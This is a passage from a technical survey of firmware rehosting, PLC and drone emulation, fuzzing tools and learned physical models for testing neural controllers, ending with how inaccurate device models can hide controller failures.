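Agents can also repair an emulation while the firmware runs. *FIRMCURE* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 21 firmware images from Linux-based devices, and 19 ended up with a network service that responded to requests. Some of the repairs bypass code that waits for missing hardware. This is acceptable when testing a router's web page, but in a controller the bypassed code might be the check that detects a failed sensor.

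### Errors that don't stop the firmware

Researchers catch many errors in generated models by looking for contradictions, running programs that work on real chips, and comparing the firmware's path through its code with a recording. These checks work best when an error stops the firmware or changes its path, so they may miss a wrong sensor value that does neither.

SEmu made an error of this kind. On one chip, the firmware sets the resolution of the analogue-to-digital converter's readings in a register. The manual did not describe how this setting changes the result, so SEmu had no rule for it and cut the readings to the wrong length. The firmware still ran, and SEmu's diagnostic tool found no fault. Zhou and colleagues noticed the missing rule only when they compared SEmu with QEMU's hand-written model. But QEMU's model never set the converter's "conversion complete" flag, so the manufacturer's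 demonstration program hung.

Suppose a PLC sets its converter to 8 bits, so that a reading of 255 means a full tank. If the device model returns a 12-bit value anyway, a tank that is a tenth full produces a reading of about 410. The program would then keep the pump off as if the tank were overfull, even though every status bit and interrupt was correct. A learned controller, which none of these projects tested, could make the error harder to notice, because a neural network computes a command from any number it receives.

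## How far has industrial PLC firmware been run without its hardware?

P2IM and several later systems ran the same PLC firmware, which was communication software compiled for an ordinary microcontroller. The firmware of a commercial PLC is much harder to run without its hardware. Researchers have started parts of it in emulators and have separately run control programs on other computers. None of the main projects connected a control program to a simulated plant or tested a learned controller.

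### What a commercial PLC adds

Small microcontroller boards often run a single program with little or no operating system. *RT-Fuzzer* (Clements, Gomez Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that most industrial controllers use a real-time operating system or a custom embedded one, with dozens or hundreds of tasks. One task may answer network requests while another exchanges data with the input/output modules. The tasks wait for each other and for interrupts, so a missing peripheral can stall a task that never accesses it directly.

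Sensors and actuators usually connect to separate modules, which communicate with the processor over a backplane, a bus inside the PLC's rack. Vendors often design this bus themselves and keep the details private, so a tester has no manual to use in building a model of it.

An engineer writes the plant's control program separately from the firmware, in a language such as ladder logic, which resembles a diagram of electrical relays. The vendor's compiler often turns this program into a proprietary format that can run only inside the vendor's runtime, which supplies its inputs, runs its scan cycle and handles its errors. *FieldFuzz* (Bytes, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes these runtimes as almost complete operating systems. It studies the Codesys runtime, which more than 400 devices from about 80 vendors use. Some versions are packed to prevent tampering, which makes them harder to analyse.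 To test a controller, the tester therefore has to start the firmware, load a control program and give it inputs.

### Replacing library functions instead of registers

*HALucinator* (Clements, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) avoided modelling registers by replacing the library functions that use them. If a firmware image sends text over a serial port, for example, HALucinator first has to find the vendor's "send" function in the compiled code. It compares each function with those in the vendor's published library, first by counts of code blocks and calls, then by the instructions themselves. If two functions still look the same, it checks which functions they call and which call them.

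An engineer then writes a handler, a short piece of code that runs in place of the library function. The handler for "send" copies the text out of the firmware's memory and passes it to a general model of a serial port, which can forward it to a terminal on the PC. For another vendor's library, the engineer writes a new handler but reuses the serial-port model. Some handlers do almost nothing. For example, one vendor's clock-setup function would loop forever in the emulator, so its handler only reports success.

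HALucinator ran 16 demonstration programs for development boards. Without HALucinator, the QEMU emulator stopped within the first 39 code blocks of each program. One program contained a ladder logic interpreter, but none was commercial PLC firmware.

### Sandia's scale from 0 to 5

In *Is Your Firmware Real or Re-Hosted?* (2021), Clements, Carpenter and colleagues, mostly from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, extended HALucinator to VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system. They tried it on three devices: Schneider Electric's Modicon 340 PLC, its SCADAPack 350 (a remote terminal unit, which monitors and controls equipment at a distant site) and a Hughes satellite terminal.

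VxWorks separates its general code from the code for a particular circuit board, so the researchers could replace functions at that boundary. File operations went to a folder on the PC, serial data and Ethernet frames went to HALucinator's server, and a software timer raised the interrupt that makes VxWorks switch between tasks. The older VxWorks versions on these devices also store many function names in the firmware, which gave the researchers names for 53% of the Modicon's functions and 76% of the SCADAPack's.

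They proposed a scale for how useful a rehosted device is:

| Level | What works | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least one instruction executes | Inspecting a few points in the code |
| 1 | The operating system begins to start up but reaches a bad state | Inspecting a few points in the code |
| 2 | At least one two-way interface works, such as a serial port | Searching for vulnerabilities |
| 3 | The core operating system works, including files, task scheduling and networking | Searching for vulnerabilities |
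| 4 | Some of the device's own applications work, and selected interfaces match the real device | Virtual testbeds |
| 5 | All applications work, and the device seems nearly identical from outside | Virtual testbeds |

A controller test needs at least level 4, because the task that runs the plant's program is one of the device's own applications. Even level 5 may not be enough, since it allows differences in timing and internal state.

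### Where the three devices stopped

Clements and colleagues did not assign a level to each device, but their definitions give a fair idea. The SCADAPack got furthest, completing its start-up, using its file system, and sending and receiving serial data and Ethernet frames. Its networking was still slow and limited, which puts it at level 2, close to level 3. The researchers had started it as if after a factory reset, so it was unconfigured and had no control program to run.

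The Modicon stopped in the last major function of its start-up, waiting for data from an SD card that the researchers had not modelled. Its system clock was not running, so it couldn't switch between tasks normally. It wrote messages to a serial port but had no working two-way interface, so it reached level 1. The satellite terminal finished starting up but reported 170 errors. The researchers could type commands into its VxWorks shell, so it reached level 2.

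Much of this progress came from skipping code. Of the 13 handlers for the SCADAPack's own start-up functions, ten did nothing or returned a fixed value. Two others returned the contents of a memory chip, which the researchers had copied from a physical SCADAPack. Skipping a function can leave out data that later code needs, which the researchers list as a current limitation.

The emulated system clock also ran much more slowly than the real one, because each replaced function paused the emulator to run Python code. A simulated process could therefore change too much between scans, as with Conware's timer interrupts.

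### Are learned peripherals unsuitable for high fidelity?

Clements and colleagues considered two alternatives to their approach: peripherals learned from recordings, as in PRETENDER, and peripherals whose values come from a fuzzer, as in P2IM. They judged both "unsuitable for high fidelity emulation" because both limit the tester's control over the emulated devices. They also objected that neither accepts external inputs, so a tester can't connect the emulated device to a larger simulated system.

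The second objection is too strong for PRETENDER, which let testers send new data through a serial port. But it holds for sensors, because neither system's sensor readings respond to the firmware's commands.

Lei and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion. They write that methods that adapt register values to each firmware image are designed to explore its states, not to emulate faithfully.

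The judgement is now too broad if it covers every use of machine learning. FlexEmu uses a language model, while Wang and colleagues wrote rules from manuals. Both methods describe how the hardware itself behaves, so they could give a tester much of the control that Clements and colleagues wanted. But so far their developers have tested them on microcontrollers with public manuals or driver code, not on a commercial PLC with proprietary input/output modules.

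Replacing functions also has limits. Li and colleagues found that methods that depend on abstraction layers do not readily extend to firmware the tester knows little about. The Sandia team had an advantage that testers of other PLCs may not have, because VxWorks left function names in the firmware.

### RT-Fuzzer: starting one task at a time

Five years later, Clements and colleagues, a team led from Sandia, returned to the Modicon but no longer tried to start the whole PLC. Their system, RT-Fuzzer, starts the core of the operating system and then only the task that the tester wants to fuzz.

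RT-Fuzzer lets the firmware's kernel start, then replaces the first task, which would normally initialise the hardware. The replacement sets up memory, the clock library, a file system held in RAM and a few other services, and calls the start-up function of the chosen task. When that task tries to read from the network, RT-Fuzzer saves the state of the whole emulator. Each test begins from this saved state and supplies different data to the read function.

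RT-Fuzzer does not emulate interrupts, so the same input should always follow the same path through the code. It also replaces the network library with functions that always report a successful connection. The researchers wrote 160 lines of C to start the tasks, and only two of those lines differed among the three tasks they tested. They estimate that preparing another task takes three to six hours.

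The three tasks were servers for FTP (file transfer), SNMP (network management) and Modbus, a common protocol for exchanging data with industrial devices. The table gives the number of basic blocks that static analysis found in each task's code, and how many of them fuzzing reached in three 24-hour runs:

| Task | Original firmware | Still reachable after replacing functions | Reached by fuzzing |
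|---|---|---|---|
| FTP | 17,445 | 14,860 (85%) | 3,629 (21%) |
| SNMP | 12,176 | 6,644 (55%) | 1,270 (10%) |
| Modbus | 16,672 | 10,520 (63%) | 1,060 (6%) |

Clements and colleagues report 7.3% coverage from fuzzing SNMP, but their block counts give 10.4%. Either way, most of the code remained untested. They suggest using better starting inputs and a protocol-aware fuzzer.

RT-Fuzzer found a vulnerability in the Modicon M340's FTP server, an input-checking error that could stop the PLC from working. Schneider Electric confirmed that it affected every firmware version of the M340's processors. The bug may have gone unnoticed partly because the FTP server does not start by default, and the real PLC resets after the crash without recording where it happened. RT-Fuzzer also found two bugs in NuttX, an open-source operating system.

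RT-Fuzzer did not run the Modicon's control program. The paper's diagram of a full PLC includes a ladder-logic engine, a task for backplane input and output, and a watchdog, which normally resets a system that stops responding. RT-Fuzzer started none of these. A Modbus message could therefore change a stored value, but no control program would act on it.

Leaving out the other tasks makes sense when looking for bugs in a network server, because running them would only slow the fuzzer down. But it also prevents the fuzzer from finding faults that arise between tasks. For example, if a burst of network messages delayed the scan cycle, a neural network in the control program might receive its readings too late. RT-Fuzzer could test the code that handles the messages but would not detect the delay.

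### Sizzler: ladder logic on other chips

Another approach is to take the control program out of the PLC. Kai Feng's University of Glasgow PhD thesis, *Fuzzing Techniques for Automated Vulnerability Detection in IoT Firmware* (2026), describes Sizzler, a fuzzer for ladder-logic programs. Open-source tools convert each program to C and compile it for one of five microcontrollers. The compiled program runs in a version of QEMU modified to support input/output pins, a sensor bus and Modbus.

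Sizzler is a fuzzer that uses machine learning to choose how to change its test inputs. It records which sequences of changes, such as flipping a bit and then inserting a value, reached new code. One neural network learns to generate similar sequences. A second learns to distinguish them from the recorded ones, and its feedback improves the first. Only the fuzzer uses machine learning, since the programs under test were ordinary ladder logic rather than learned controllers.

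Feng tested 30 programs written for tasks such as controlling traffic lights, each with one or more deliberate flaws. These programs ran, unlike the Modicon's. The fuzzer, Sizzler, reached 60% to 90% of the basic blocks in each, and 29 of the 30 crashed. Sizzler supplied the input pin values, and no simulated process responded to the outputs.

The crashes are weaker evidence about the control logic than they seem. One of the planted flaws was a race condition, in which an output changes from one scan to the next even though the inputs stay the same. A traffic light with this flaw could show the wrong colour without crashing. Feng also attributes some of the faults to the microcontroller libraries, which a commercial PLC might not contain.

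Feng fuzzed each ladder program only once, so another run could give different results. Feng also acknowledges that the faults Sizzler triggered in these PLC programs can't be triggered in commercial PLCs. Sizzler did find a previously unknown memory error in OpenPLC, an open-source PLC runtime.

### FieldFuzz: control programs in the vendor's runtime

Linux-based PLCs are easier to emulate because the tester can reuse much of the operating system. Tychalas and Maniatakos (*IFFSET*, 2020) copied the file system and kernel information from a working PLC and built an image that ran in QEMU on a desktop computer. They then fuzzed the PLC's industrial software libraries while the real device continued to control its process. Their abstract mentions no simulated process or learned controller. Lewis, Joshwa and colleagues (*Cyber Analysis of OT Through Rehosting*, 2025) rehosted two PLCs with tools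 from MIT Lincoln Laboratory to look for vulnerabilities.

For FieldFuzz, Bytes and colleagues installed the Linux version of the Codesys runtime on virtual machines rather than emulating a PLC's firmware. They worked out the runtime's network protocol, which FieldFuzz can use to write a value to any variable in the control program, run a single scan and check whether the program has crashed. FieldFuzz also works on physical PLCs.

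FieldFuzz tested 20 small programs written in Structured Text, all with deliberate memory errors. On a virtual machine, it tried an average of 568 inputs a second, compared with 68 for an earlier fuzzer, ICSFuzz, on a physical PLC. In separate tests of the runtime itself, FieldFuzz found three new vulnerabilities.

The control programs ran, but their inputs came from the fuzzer and no simulated process received their outputs. FieldFuzz still provides the basic operations needed for a closed-loop test. A tester could read the program's pump command, calculate the tank's new level, write that level to the input variable and run the next scan. This would bypass the real input/output drivers, but the program's inputs would reflect the effects of its own commands.

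The same method could probably run a neural network, though FieldFuzz's experiments did not include one. ICSML's networks also use Structured Text, and its three developers all worked on FieldFuzz.

A virtual PLC runs the control program on a general-purpose computer, so the tester doesn't need to emulate the original chip. Weaver (2026), in *In a Digitally Transformed World, PLC Differentiation Is More Challenging*, reports that only Beckhoff and Codesys offered virtual PLCs until 2023, but Siemens, Emerson and Schneider Electric now do too. The software may still behave differently from the version in a physical PLC.

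FieldFuzz's results show such differences between versions of one runtime. All 20 test programs crashed on the virtual machine within an hour, but seven did not crash on a BeagleBone, a small computer with an ARM processor. Each program had only one run, and the BeagleBone processed about half as many inputs a second, so some of the seven might have crashed with more time. In other cases the runtime itself prevented the crash. Bytes and colleagues found that the memory component of their 32-bit version blocked some of the faulty operations and logged an error, and the runtime kept going.

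## How are sensors, motors and industrial processes replaced by learned models?

FieldFuzz can read a PLC program's pump command and write a new tank level into its inputs, but it cannot calculate that level, which requires a physical model. Hand-written physical models of drones are readily available because PX4 and ArduPilot both include them. Roboticists learn models from measurements mostly when the physics is hard to write down, such as for a springy robot joint or the air around a fast drone.

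### The simulators supplied with the autopilots

A hand-written drone simulator repeats a short calculation many times per simulated second. It works out each propeller's thrust from the latest motor commands, adds up the forces and torques on the airframe, and uses Newton's laws to update the drone's motion. From the new motion it computes what the gyroscope, GPS receiver and other sensors would report, and passes these readings to the autopilot. PX4 and ArduPilot offer several versions of this arrangement:

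| Mode | Where the control code runs | Where the physics runs | What the simulated readings bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop, both autopilots | Desktop computer | Desktop computer | All sensor drivers, the chip and its timing |
| PX4 hardware-in-the-loop | Flight controller board | A separate computer | Drivers of the simulated sensors |
| PX4 simulation on hardware | Flight controller board | The same board | Drivers of the simulated sensors |
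| ArduPilot simulation on hardware | Flight controller board | The same board, or an external program | Drivers of the motion sensors, GPS and compass, and usually the state estimator |

Software-in-the-loop is the fastest method. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi et al., 2026) connected both autopilots to Gazebo, a widely used open-source robot simulator, and ran them at more than 20 times real time. The simulation included camera images, laser scans and a neural network that detects objects. To balance speed and realism, the simulated laser scanner delivers four scans a second by default instead of the real scanner's ten.

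The two PX4 modes that use a real board test more of the flight code. In hardware-in-the-loop mode, according to PX4's *Hardware Simulation*, a separate computer sends its readings to the board as messages over a USB or serial cable. In simulation on hardware, the physics model is a module inside the firmware, so the tester only has to change one setting and restart the board. This module simulates the standard flight sensors but no cameras or laser scanners. It also uses processor time that would be free in a real flight, which could affect measurements of how long a neural network takes to run.

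PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* says that volunteers maintain the hardware-in-the-loop mode and that it may not work with current versions of PX4. PX4's neural modes were added recently, so people testing them may have to run the physics simulation on the flight controller board instead.

ArduPilot can run its desktop simulation on the autopilot board. ArduPilot's *Simulation on Hardware* recommends this for checking missions, the movement of control surfaces and safety devices such as parachutes. The standard firmware does not contain the simulation, so the tester normally compiles a special version, which differs slightly from the software that will fly. The recommended settings switch the state estimator to a simulated type that takes the drone's attitude directly from the physics model. A controller under test would therefore receive the attitude without the errors that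 an estimator makes on a real drone.

### An integrator that ran ten times too fast

Hand-written simulators contain mistakes too. The developers of CrazyS, a simulator for the Crazyflie quadcopter, rewrote the drone's controllers as separate programs. For years, users reported that the simulated drone did not hover properly. Giuseppe Silano, who maintains CrazyS, writes in a guest post for Bitcraze that he had always blamed the controller's tuning.

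Silano found that the drone drifted 0.9 metres and turned by 9 degrees in a minute of hovering. In a newer version of Gazebo, it hit the ground after 67 seconds. The controller adds up its past errors, and the code for this used an interval of 10 milliseconds between readings. The readings actually came every millisecond, so the sum grew ten times too fast. Once the code used the real interval, the drone held its position.

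The physics was correct, and each line of the controller was correct given its assumption about time. A similar problem appeared when Silano moved CrazyS to newer software. On a busy computer, timers drifted by up to 20% from the simulated clock, which made a swarm of three drones unstable.

### A network that stands in for a robot's joints

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) built the best-known learned motor model to train a walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. The robot's body is easy to simulate because rigid links on good bearings closely follow textbook mechanics, but its 12 joints are harder. In each joint, a motor with its own built-in controller moves the leg through a spring, and commands arrive after delays in several layers of software and hardware. An earlier hand-written model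 of such a joint had nearly a hundred parameters.

Hwangbo and colleagues replaced this whole chain, from command to torque, with a small neural network that has three hidden layers of 32 units each. The network computes the torque from the joint's position error (the difference between the commanded and actual angles) and its velocity, each at the present moment and 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The past values help because some of the things that affect the torque, such as the motor's own speed, can't be measured, but the joint's recent motion reflects them.

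In the simulator, the walking controller chooses a target angle for each joint, and the network turns the differences between the target and actual angles into 12 torques. A conventional physics program applies these torques to the body, calculates the new joint angles and passes them back to the controller. The networks take about half of the computing time, but the simulation still runs roughly a thousand times faster than real time.

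Collecting the training data took less than four minutes. A simple program moved the robot's feet up and down in sine waves while the researchers pushed the robot by hand. They recorded 400 samples a second from each of the 12 joints, which gave more than a million samples. The waves had to cover frequencies from 1 to 25 cycles a second, because with a narrower range the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally.

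On data held back from training, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-metres, for joints that can produce up to 40. An idealised model in which the motor delivers any torque instantly had an error of 3.55 on the same data. The network's error rose to 0.97 on data from the robot walking under its new controllers, presumably because these moved the joints in ways that the sine waves had not. A tester would face the same increase, since a motor model's published error usually comes from data like its training data, and each new controller may move the motor differently.

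The network was still accurate enough to train controllers that walked on the real robot. Controllers trained with the idealised motor, or with a hand-written joint model the researchers had tuned for more than a week, could not take a single step on it. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect the delays caused these failures.

Their method assumes that each joint works independently of the others. They warn that this may not be true of hydraulic robots, where several joints share one pressure reservoir and a hard push by one leg weakens the others. The approach became popular for electric legs. In 2020, several of the same researchers used an actuator network again to train ANYmal to walk over rough ground.

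### Learned corrections for air and position errors

The airflow around a quadcopter is difficult to model at high speed. Each propeller flies through air that the others have disturbed, and its thrust changes as the drone moves. Researchers therefore often keep the physics equations and learn only the difference between the equations' predictions and the measured motion. Learning all of the drone's dynamics from flight data would ignore known physics, and the resulting model may fail in flight conditions outside the data.

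*NeuroBEM* (2021), an influential model of drone flight by Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich, computes the propellers' forces from an established theory of rotor blades. A neural network then predicts the remaining force and torque from the drone's recent motion and motor speeds. The training data came from flights at up to 65 km/h in a large motion-capture hall. The combined model's prediction errors were about half those of earlier models.

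Two years later, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues used learned corrections to train Swift, a neural controller that won races against three human champions. They applied one correction to the simulated forces and another to the drone's estimate of its own position, which drifts when the drone relies on its camera. The position correction is a learned sensor model that lets the controller practise with the kind of wrong estimates it will receive in a race. A simulator that gave the controller its true position would leave these errors out.

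### Seventeen numbers for a small drone

Many drones fly slowly enough that their aerodynamics can be modelled without a neural network. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless*, Gräfe, Scherer and colleagues (2026) modelled a version of the Crazyflie drone with stronger motors, released in early 2025. They wrote the equations by hand and used measurements only to set the constants, an approach engineers call system identification.

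The model describes the drone with 17 numbers: three each for position, velocity and rotation rate, four for orientation and four for the motors' speeds. Its inputs are four motor commands between 0 and 1. Each motor follows a simple rule:

change in speed per second = (2,900 × command − speed) / 0.05

Speeds are in radians per second, and 2,900 is the speed at full command. The 0.05 is a time constant of 50 milliseconds, the time the motor takes to get about 63% of the way to a new speed. In the PX4 flight test, Hegre and colleagues blamed inaccurate time constants for the mismatch in their motor commands. Gräfe and colleagues measured theirs in flight, using an infrared sensor that detected a reflective band under the propeller.

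For the thrust, they put the drone on a scale with a rotating arm and ran one motor at a time. If s is the motor's speed as a share of 2,900, the fitted curve is:

thrust in newtons = 0.562s² − 0.23s³ − 0.043s

At 55% of full speed, each propeller produces about 0.108 newtons of thrust. Four of them produce 0.43 newtons, which equals the weight of the 44-gram drone, so it hovers.

To find how strongly the airframe resists rotation, the researchers made the real drone spin for about half a second by giving its motors unequal commands. They then adjusted the simulated drone by hand until it spun the same way. Propeller guards add only four grams but raise the resistance to rolling by 83%, because their weight sits far from the centre, so a tester who adds or removes them has to measure again.

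The sensor model is much simpler. A fixed delay of 8 milliseconds represents the state estimator, the filters and the radio link to the motion-capture system.

Gräfe and colleagues tested the model on two recorded manoeuvres that they had not used to fit it. They started the simulated drone in the recorded state, gave it the same motor commands and compared the two paths. The simulation captured the real behaviour for about 200 milliseconds, then drifted increasingly far from it. A small error in the position of the centre of gravity had a particularly large effect. Some of the difference may come from errors in the real drone's velocity, which was itself an estimate.

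Even so, the model was good enough to train two neural controllers, one to fly to a target position and stay there, and one to perform backflips. During training, the researchers varied the simulated drone's mass by up to 10%, and its thrust, motor response and resistance to rotation by up to 20%, so that the controllers could not rely on exact values. With the position controller, the real drone hovered an average of 43 millimetres from its target, compared with 285 millimetres when the controller was trained without these variations. Widening the variations by half increased the average distance to 71 millimetres, because a controller that has to cope with very different drones does less well on any one of them.

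### How small errors grow

A simulator starts each step from the result of the last one, so its errors can compound. Suppose that, from any state the simulation visits, one step of the model differs from the real result by at most e. Suppose also that one step of the real machine multiplies a small difference between two starting states by at most L.

After the first step, the simulation is wrong by at most e. During the second step this error can grow to Le, and the model adds a new error of up to e. The third step multiplies the total by L again and adds another e. After T steps, the error is therefore at most

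e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1)

The size of L matters far more than it first appears to:

| Growth factor L | Largest error after 50 steps | What happens to the bound after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 10e | It stays below 10e |
| 1 | 50e | It rises by e at each step |
| 1.05 | about 209e | It doubles roughly every 14 steps |

For L = 1, the formula would divide by zero, but the sum on the left is simply T times e.

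Gräfe and colleagues tested their model in time steps of 4 milliseconds, so the 200 milliseconds for which it stayed accurate are 50 steps. They did not measure L, and the formula gives only an upper limit, since errors in opposite directions can cancel. But the formula explains how a model can be very accurate from one step to the next and still end up far from the real drone.

Feedback can lower L. In the accuracy test, the simulated drone followed a recording of motor commands, so nothing corrected its drift. With a controller in the loop, the drift can stay small, as it did on the PX4 drone's square path. This helps explain why a model that follows the real drone for only a fifth of a second could be used to train a controller that hovers indefinitely in simulation and works in reality. It also means that a model that is trustworthy for a stable controller can be misleading for one that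 is close to losing control, because L then rises above 1.

The formula is also valid only if e holds in every state the simulation reaches. An error measured on recordings held back from training, like that of Hwangbo and colleagues' motor network, does not guarantee this.

### Models of water plants

A tank is much simpler than a drone. Its level changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. If the flows are equal, two slightly different levels stay the same distance apart, so L is 1 and errors add up without multiplying. If a model overstates the rise in level by 0.1 millimetres per second, its predicted level will be 36 centimetres too high after an hour, unless the control program reacts to the level in the meantime.

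A whole plant is harder to describe because its pumps wear, its filters clog and the effects of chemical dosing appear minutes later. Engineers seldom have equations for all of this, but PLCs usually log their sensor readings and outputs, which can serve as training data. The best-known examples come from two small working plants at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, one that purifies water and one that distributes it.

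Chen, Poskitt and colleagues (2019) trained models on logs from both plants. The models use the current sensor readings and the settings of the pumps and valves to predict the sensor readings a short time later. A search program used these predictions to look for combinations of settings that would lead to dangerous flows, pressures or tank levels. It found ways to bring the plants into 27 different unsafe states, including six that an established collection of test attacks had missed.

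In that study, the model only had to guide the search, because the results could be checked on the plants themselves. A model that replaces the plant must be more accurate, because the tester has no plant to check it against. Like PRETENDER's recordings, the logs cover only what happened while they were made. If the existing control program always stops the pump before the tank is full, the logs never show a full tank with the pump still running, but a faulty new controller might cause that. A hand-written equation would handle that case correctly, at least until the tank overflowed.

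Controller tests therefore often use hand-written physical models of industrial systems. For example, *Sandbox-Enabled Digital Twin for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Udeshi, Raz and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard open-source program for calculating power flows.

### Video generators as test environments

Controllers that use camera images need a model that produces images. Conventional simulators render them from three-dimensional scenes that someone has to build. A video model can instead learn from recordings how a scene changes when a robot moves.

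In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team described a test system based on Veo, the company's video generator. The system takes starting images from the robot's cameras and the movements the robot's controller has chosen, and generates the images the cameras would record next. The controller uses these images to choose its next movements. The loop is closed, as in a physics simulator, but the program contains no explicit masses or forces. The team can also edit the starting image, for instance to add an unfamiliar object, and check whether the controller behaves safely.

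To check whether the generated trials were realistic, the team ran more than 1,600 trials on a real two-armed robot, with eight versions of its controller and five tasks. The video system correctly predicted which versions would perform better, including in scenes with new objects or backgrounds. This ranking is useful for choosing between controllers, but a safety tester usually needs to know how often one controller fails, which is harder to predict.

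A video model is also of limited use for the controllers in a drone's firmware or a PLC because it produces images, while a flight controller needs rotation rates hundreds of times a second and a PLC needs levels, pressures and temperatures.

### Connecting an emulated chip to a simulated machine

To test a learned controller together with its firmware, a tester has to connect a physical model to the peripheral models covered earlier. The connection has to convert the physical model's rotation rates into register values, and the firmware's timer settings into propeller speeds. It also has to keep the chip and the machine on the same clock.

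*RoSÉ* (Nikiforov, Dong and colleagues, 2023) synchronizes a drone simulator with a processor that has not been built yet. It runs the processor's design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can configure to behave like another circuit, and connects it to the drone simulator AirSim. Neither simulator may run ahead of the other. If the processor runs at 1 GHz and AirSim computes 60 frames per simulated second, the processor runs for about 16 million clock cycles, then waits until AirSim has moved the drone forward by one frame. The result is exact to the clock cycle and doesn't depend on how fast either simulator runs. An ordinary software simulation at this level of detail would take more than a year to simulate a three-minute flight.

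RoSÉ's tutorial describes experiments in which neural networks control the simulated drone. But the simulated processor is a companion computer, which tells the drone where to go. The flight controller, which keeps the drone level, is modeled on AirSim's side, so the flight controller's firmware doesn't run. Sixty exchanges a second would also be too few for a network that controls the motors directly, as PX4's does.

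*MEbots* (Pollo, Hamdi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a complete test. It simulates a Crazyflie drone with an add-on board that carries a camera and a second processor. A nearly cycle-accurate emulator runs the second processor's program, which includes a neural network with 8-bit weights. When the program requests an image, a model of the camera fetches one from Webots, a robot simulator, and the program checks a status register until the image is ready. The network then computes how fast the drone should turn, and another message carries this command back to Webots. Before each exchange, Webots advances to the emulated chip's time, rounded to the Webots time step.

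The drone had to fly through a square gate that had a 40-centimetre opening and was near the edge of the camera's view. It succeeded at 0.1 and 0.2 km/h, bumped into the frame but got through at 0.3, and failed to enter the gate at 0.4 and 0.5. Safety testers look for this kind of limit, which depends on both the network's accuracy and the time the chip needs to compute each answer. In most robot simulators, the controller would react instantly or after a fixed delay.

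Pollo and colleagues built MEbots mainly to estimate battery life, and that is the only result they checked against the real drone. The simulation predicted 6 minutes and 50 seconds of flight, and the manufacturer states 7 minutes. They report no real flights through a gate. Like RoSÉ, MEbots does not emulate the firmware on the drone's main chip, which includes the gyroscope driver and state estimator.

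Udeshi and colleagues combined the two layers for a PLC. They ran the unmodified OpenPLC runtime in QEMU on an emulated processor like that of a Raspberry Pi, and connected it over a simulated network to a model of a power grid with 14 connection points. The PLC program controlled one generator. Three seconds into a 60-second run, demand at a distant point rose by 20 megawatts, and the program adjusted the generator's power in response. The program's commands affected the next frequency reading, so the test ran in a closed loop.

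The controller was a classical PI (proportional-integral) controller. All its inputs and outputs travelled as network messages, so the test needed no models of converters or output pins. Udeshi and colleagues suggest using the same method for robots, with the robot's control software running in the emulator and a physics simulator running outside it. They leave developing this, including synchronising the clocks, to future work.

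Other projects address parts of the same problem. Mohr's master's thesis connects SimBricks, a framework for simulating complete computer systems, to Gazebo and synchronizes their clocks. Mohr tried it with ArduPilot, whose standard controllers are hand-written. *Dvatar* builds drone simulations from compiled firmware and adds virtual sensors and actuators, according to *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026). *EmbedGym* (2026) emulates a microcontroller and the parts around it so that AI coding agents can test the firmware they write. An agent can change a sensor's value at a chosen time and observe the firmware's response, but the agent has to supply the values itself.

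As of early December 2026, no public system appears to run a learned controller inside rehosted drone or PLC firmware against a physical model of the machine. The Crazyflie probably comes closest to having all the parts. Bitcraze's Renode emulation runs the drone's firmware but doesn't simulate flight. The company is also developing Simmyflie, which compiles much of the firmware and a physics model into one desktop program. Simmyflie simulates flight without emulating the chip, and Bitcraze still lists motion-sensor simulation as a planned feature. Gräfe and colleagues have published a measured physical model of the brushless Crazyflie and the means to train neural controllers for it, but the Renode emulation represents the older Crazyflie 2.1. An emulator for the brushless version would also have to model the separate small processor for each motor.

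## How can an inaccurate device model hide a failure?

A missed failure occurs when a controller passes a test on the device model but would fail the same test on the device. The errors in a device model that can cause this fall into six groups:

| Error in the device model | A controller fault it could hide |
|---|---|
| Commands have no effect on later readings | An output with its sign reversed |
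| Readings are impossible or contradict each other | Slow drift that builds up only over a long run of normal readings |
| Delays or durations are wrong | An oscillation that keeps growing |
| Fault conditions are missing | A recovery manoeuvre that needs more thrust than a weak battery can supply |
| The test goes beyond the recorded or training data | Loss of control at high speed |
| The controller learned on the same model | A manoeuvre that works only because the model is wrong |

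### Commands that change nothing

The thermostat that Gustafson and colleagues tested could not lower its own temperature readings, and P2IM discards many actuator commands. A learned physical model receives every command but can still have a similar weakness.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines robot world models, which are neural networks that predict the results of a robot's movements. The researchers altered the movements in recordings of successful tasks, for example by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. One world model scored each attempt, with 0.5 as the line between failure and success. It scored about 80% of 484 verified failures as successes. On average, successful movements scored only 0.003 higher than failed ones, so the prediction hardly depended on what the robot did.

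Xu and colleagues point out that the training data often contain only one sequence of movements for each starting situation. A network can therefore match all its data by predicting the outcome from the starting situation alone. When they added the altered movements and their true outcomes to the training data, the share of failures scored as successes fell to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. On a physical robot arm, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%.

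Training on successes alone doesn't always cause this problem. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a world model that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as a robot stopping short of its target. The model may have learned about failures in its earlier, broader training. The paper's evidence is a set of example sequences, though, whereas Xu and colleagues counted how often predictions matched known outcomes.

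### Readings that contradict each other

Wang and colleagues describe how an emulator can mix parts of different Bluetooth packets. The firmware then drops or misprocesses the result, so the code that should have received a packet goes untested.

A sensor reading can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a gyroscope's 16-bit reading falls from 256 to 255 while the driver is reading it one byte at a time. If the driver reads the high byte before the change and the low byte after it, it gets 1 and 255, which combine to make 511, about twice the real rotation rate. Many real sensors hold both bytes steady during a read, but an emulator that takes each byte separately from the fuzzer's input does not.

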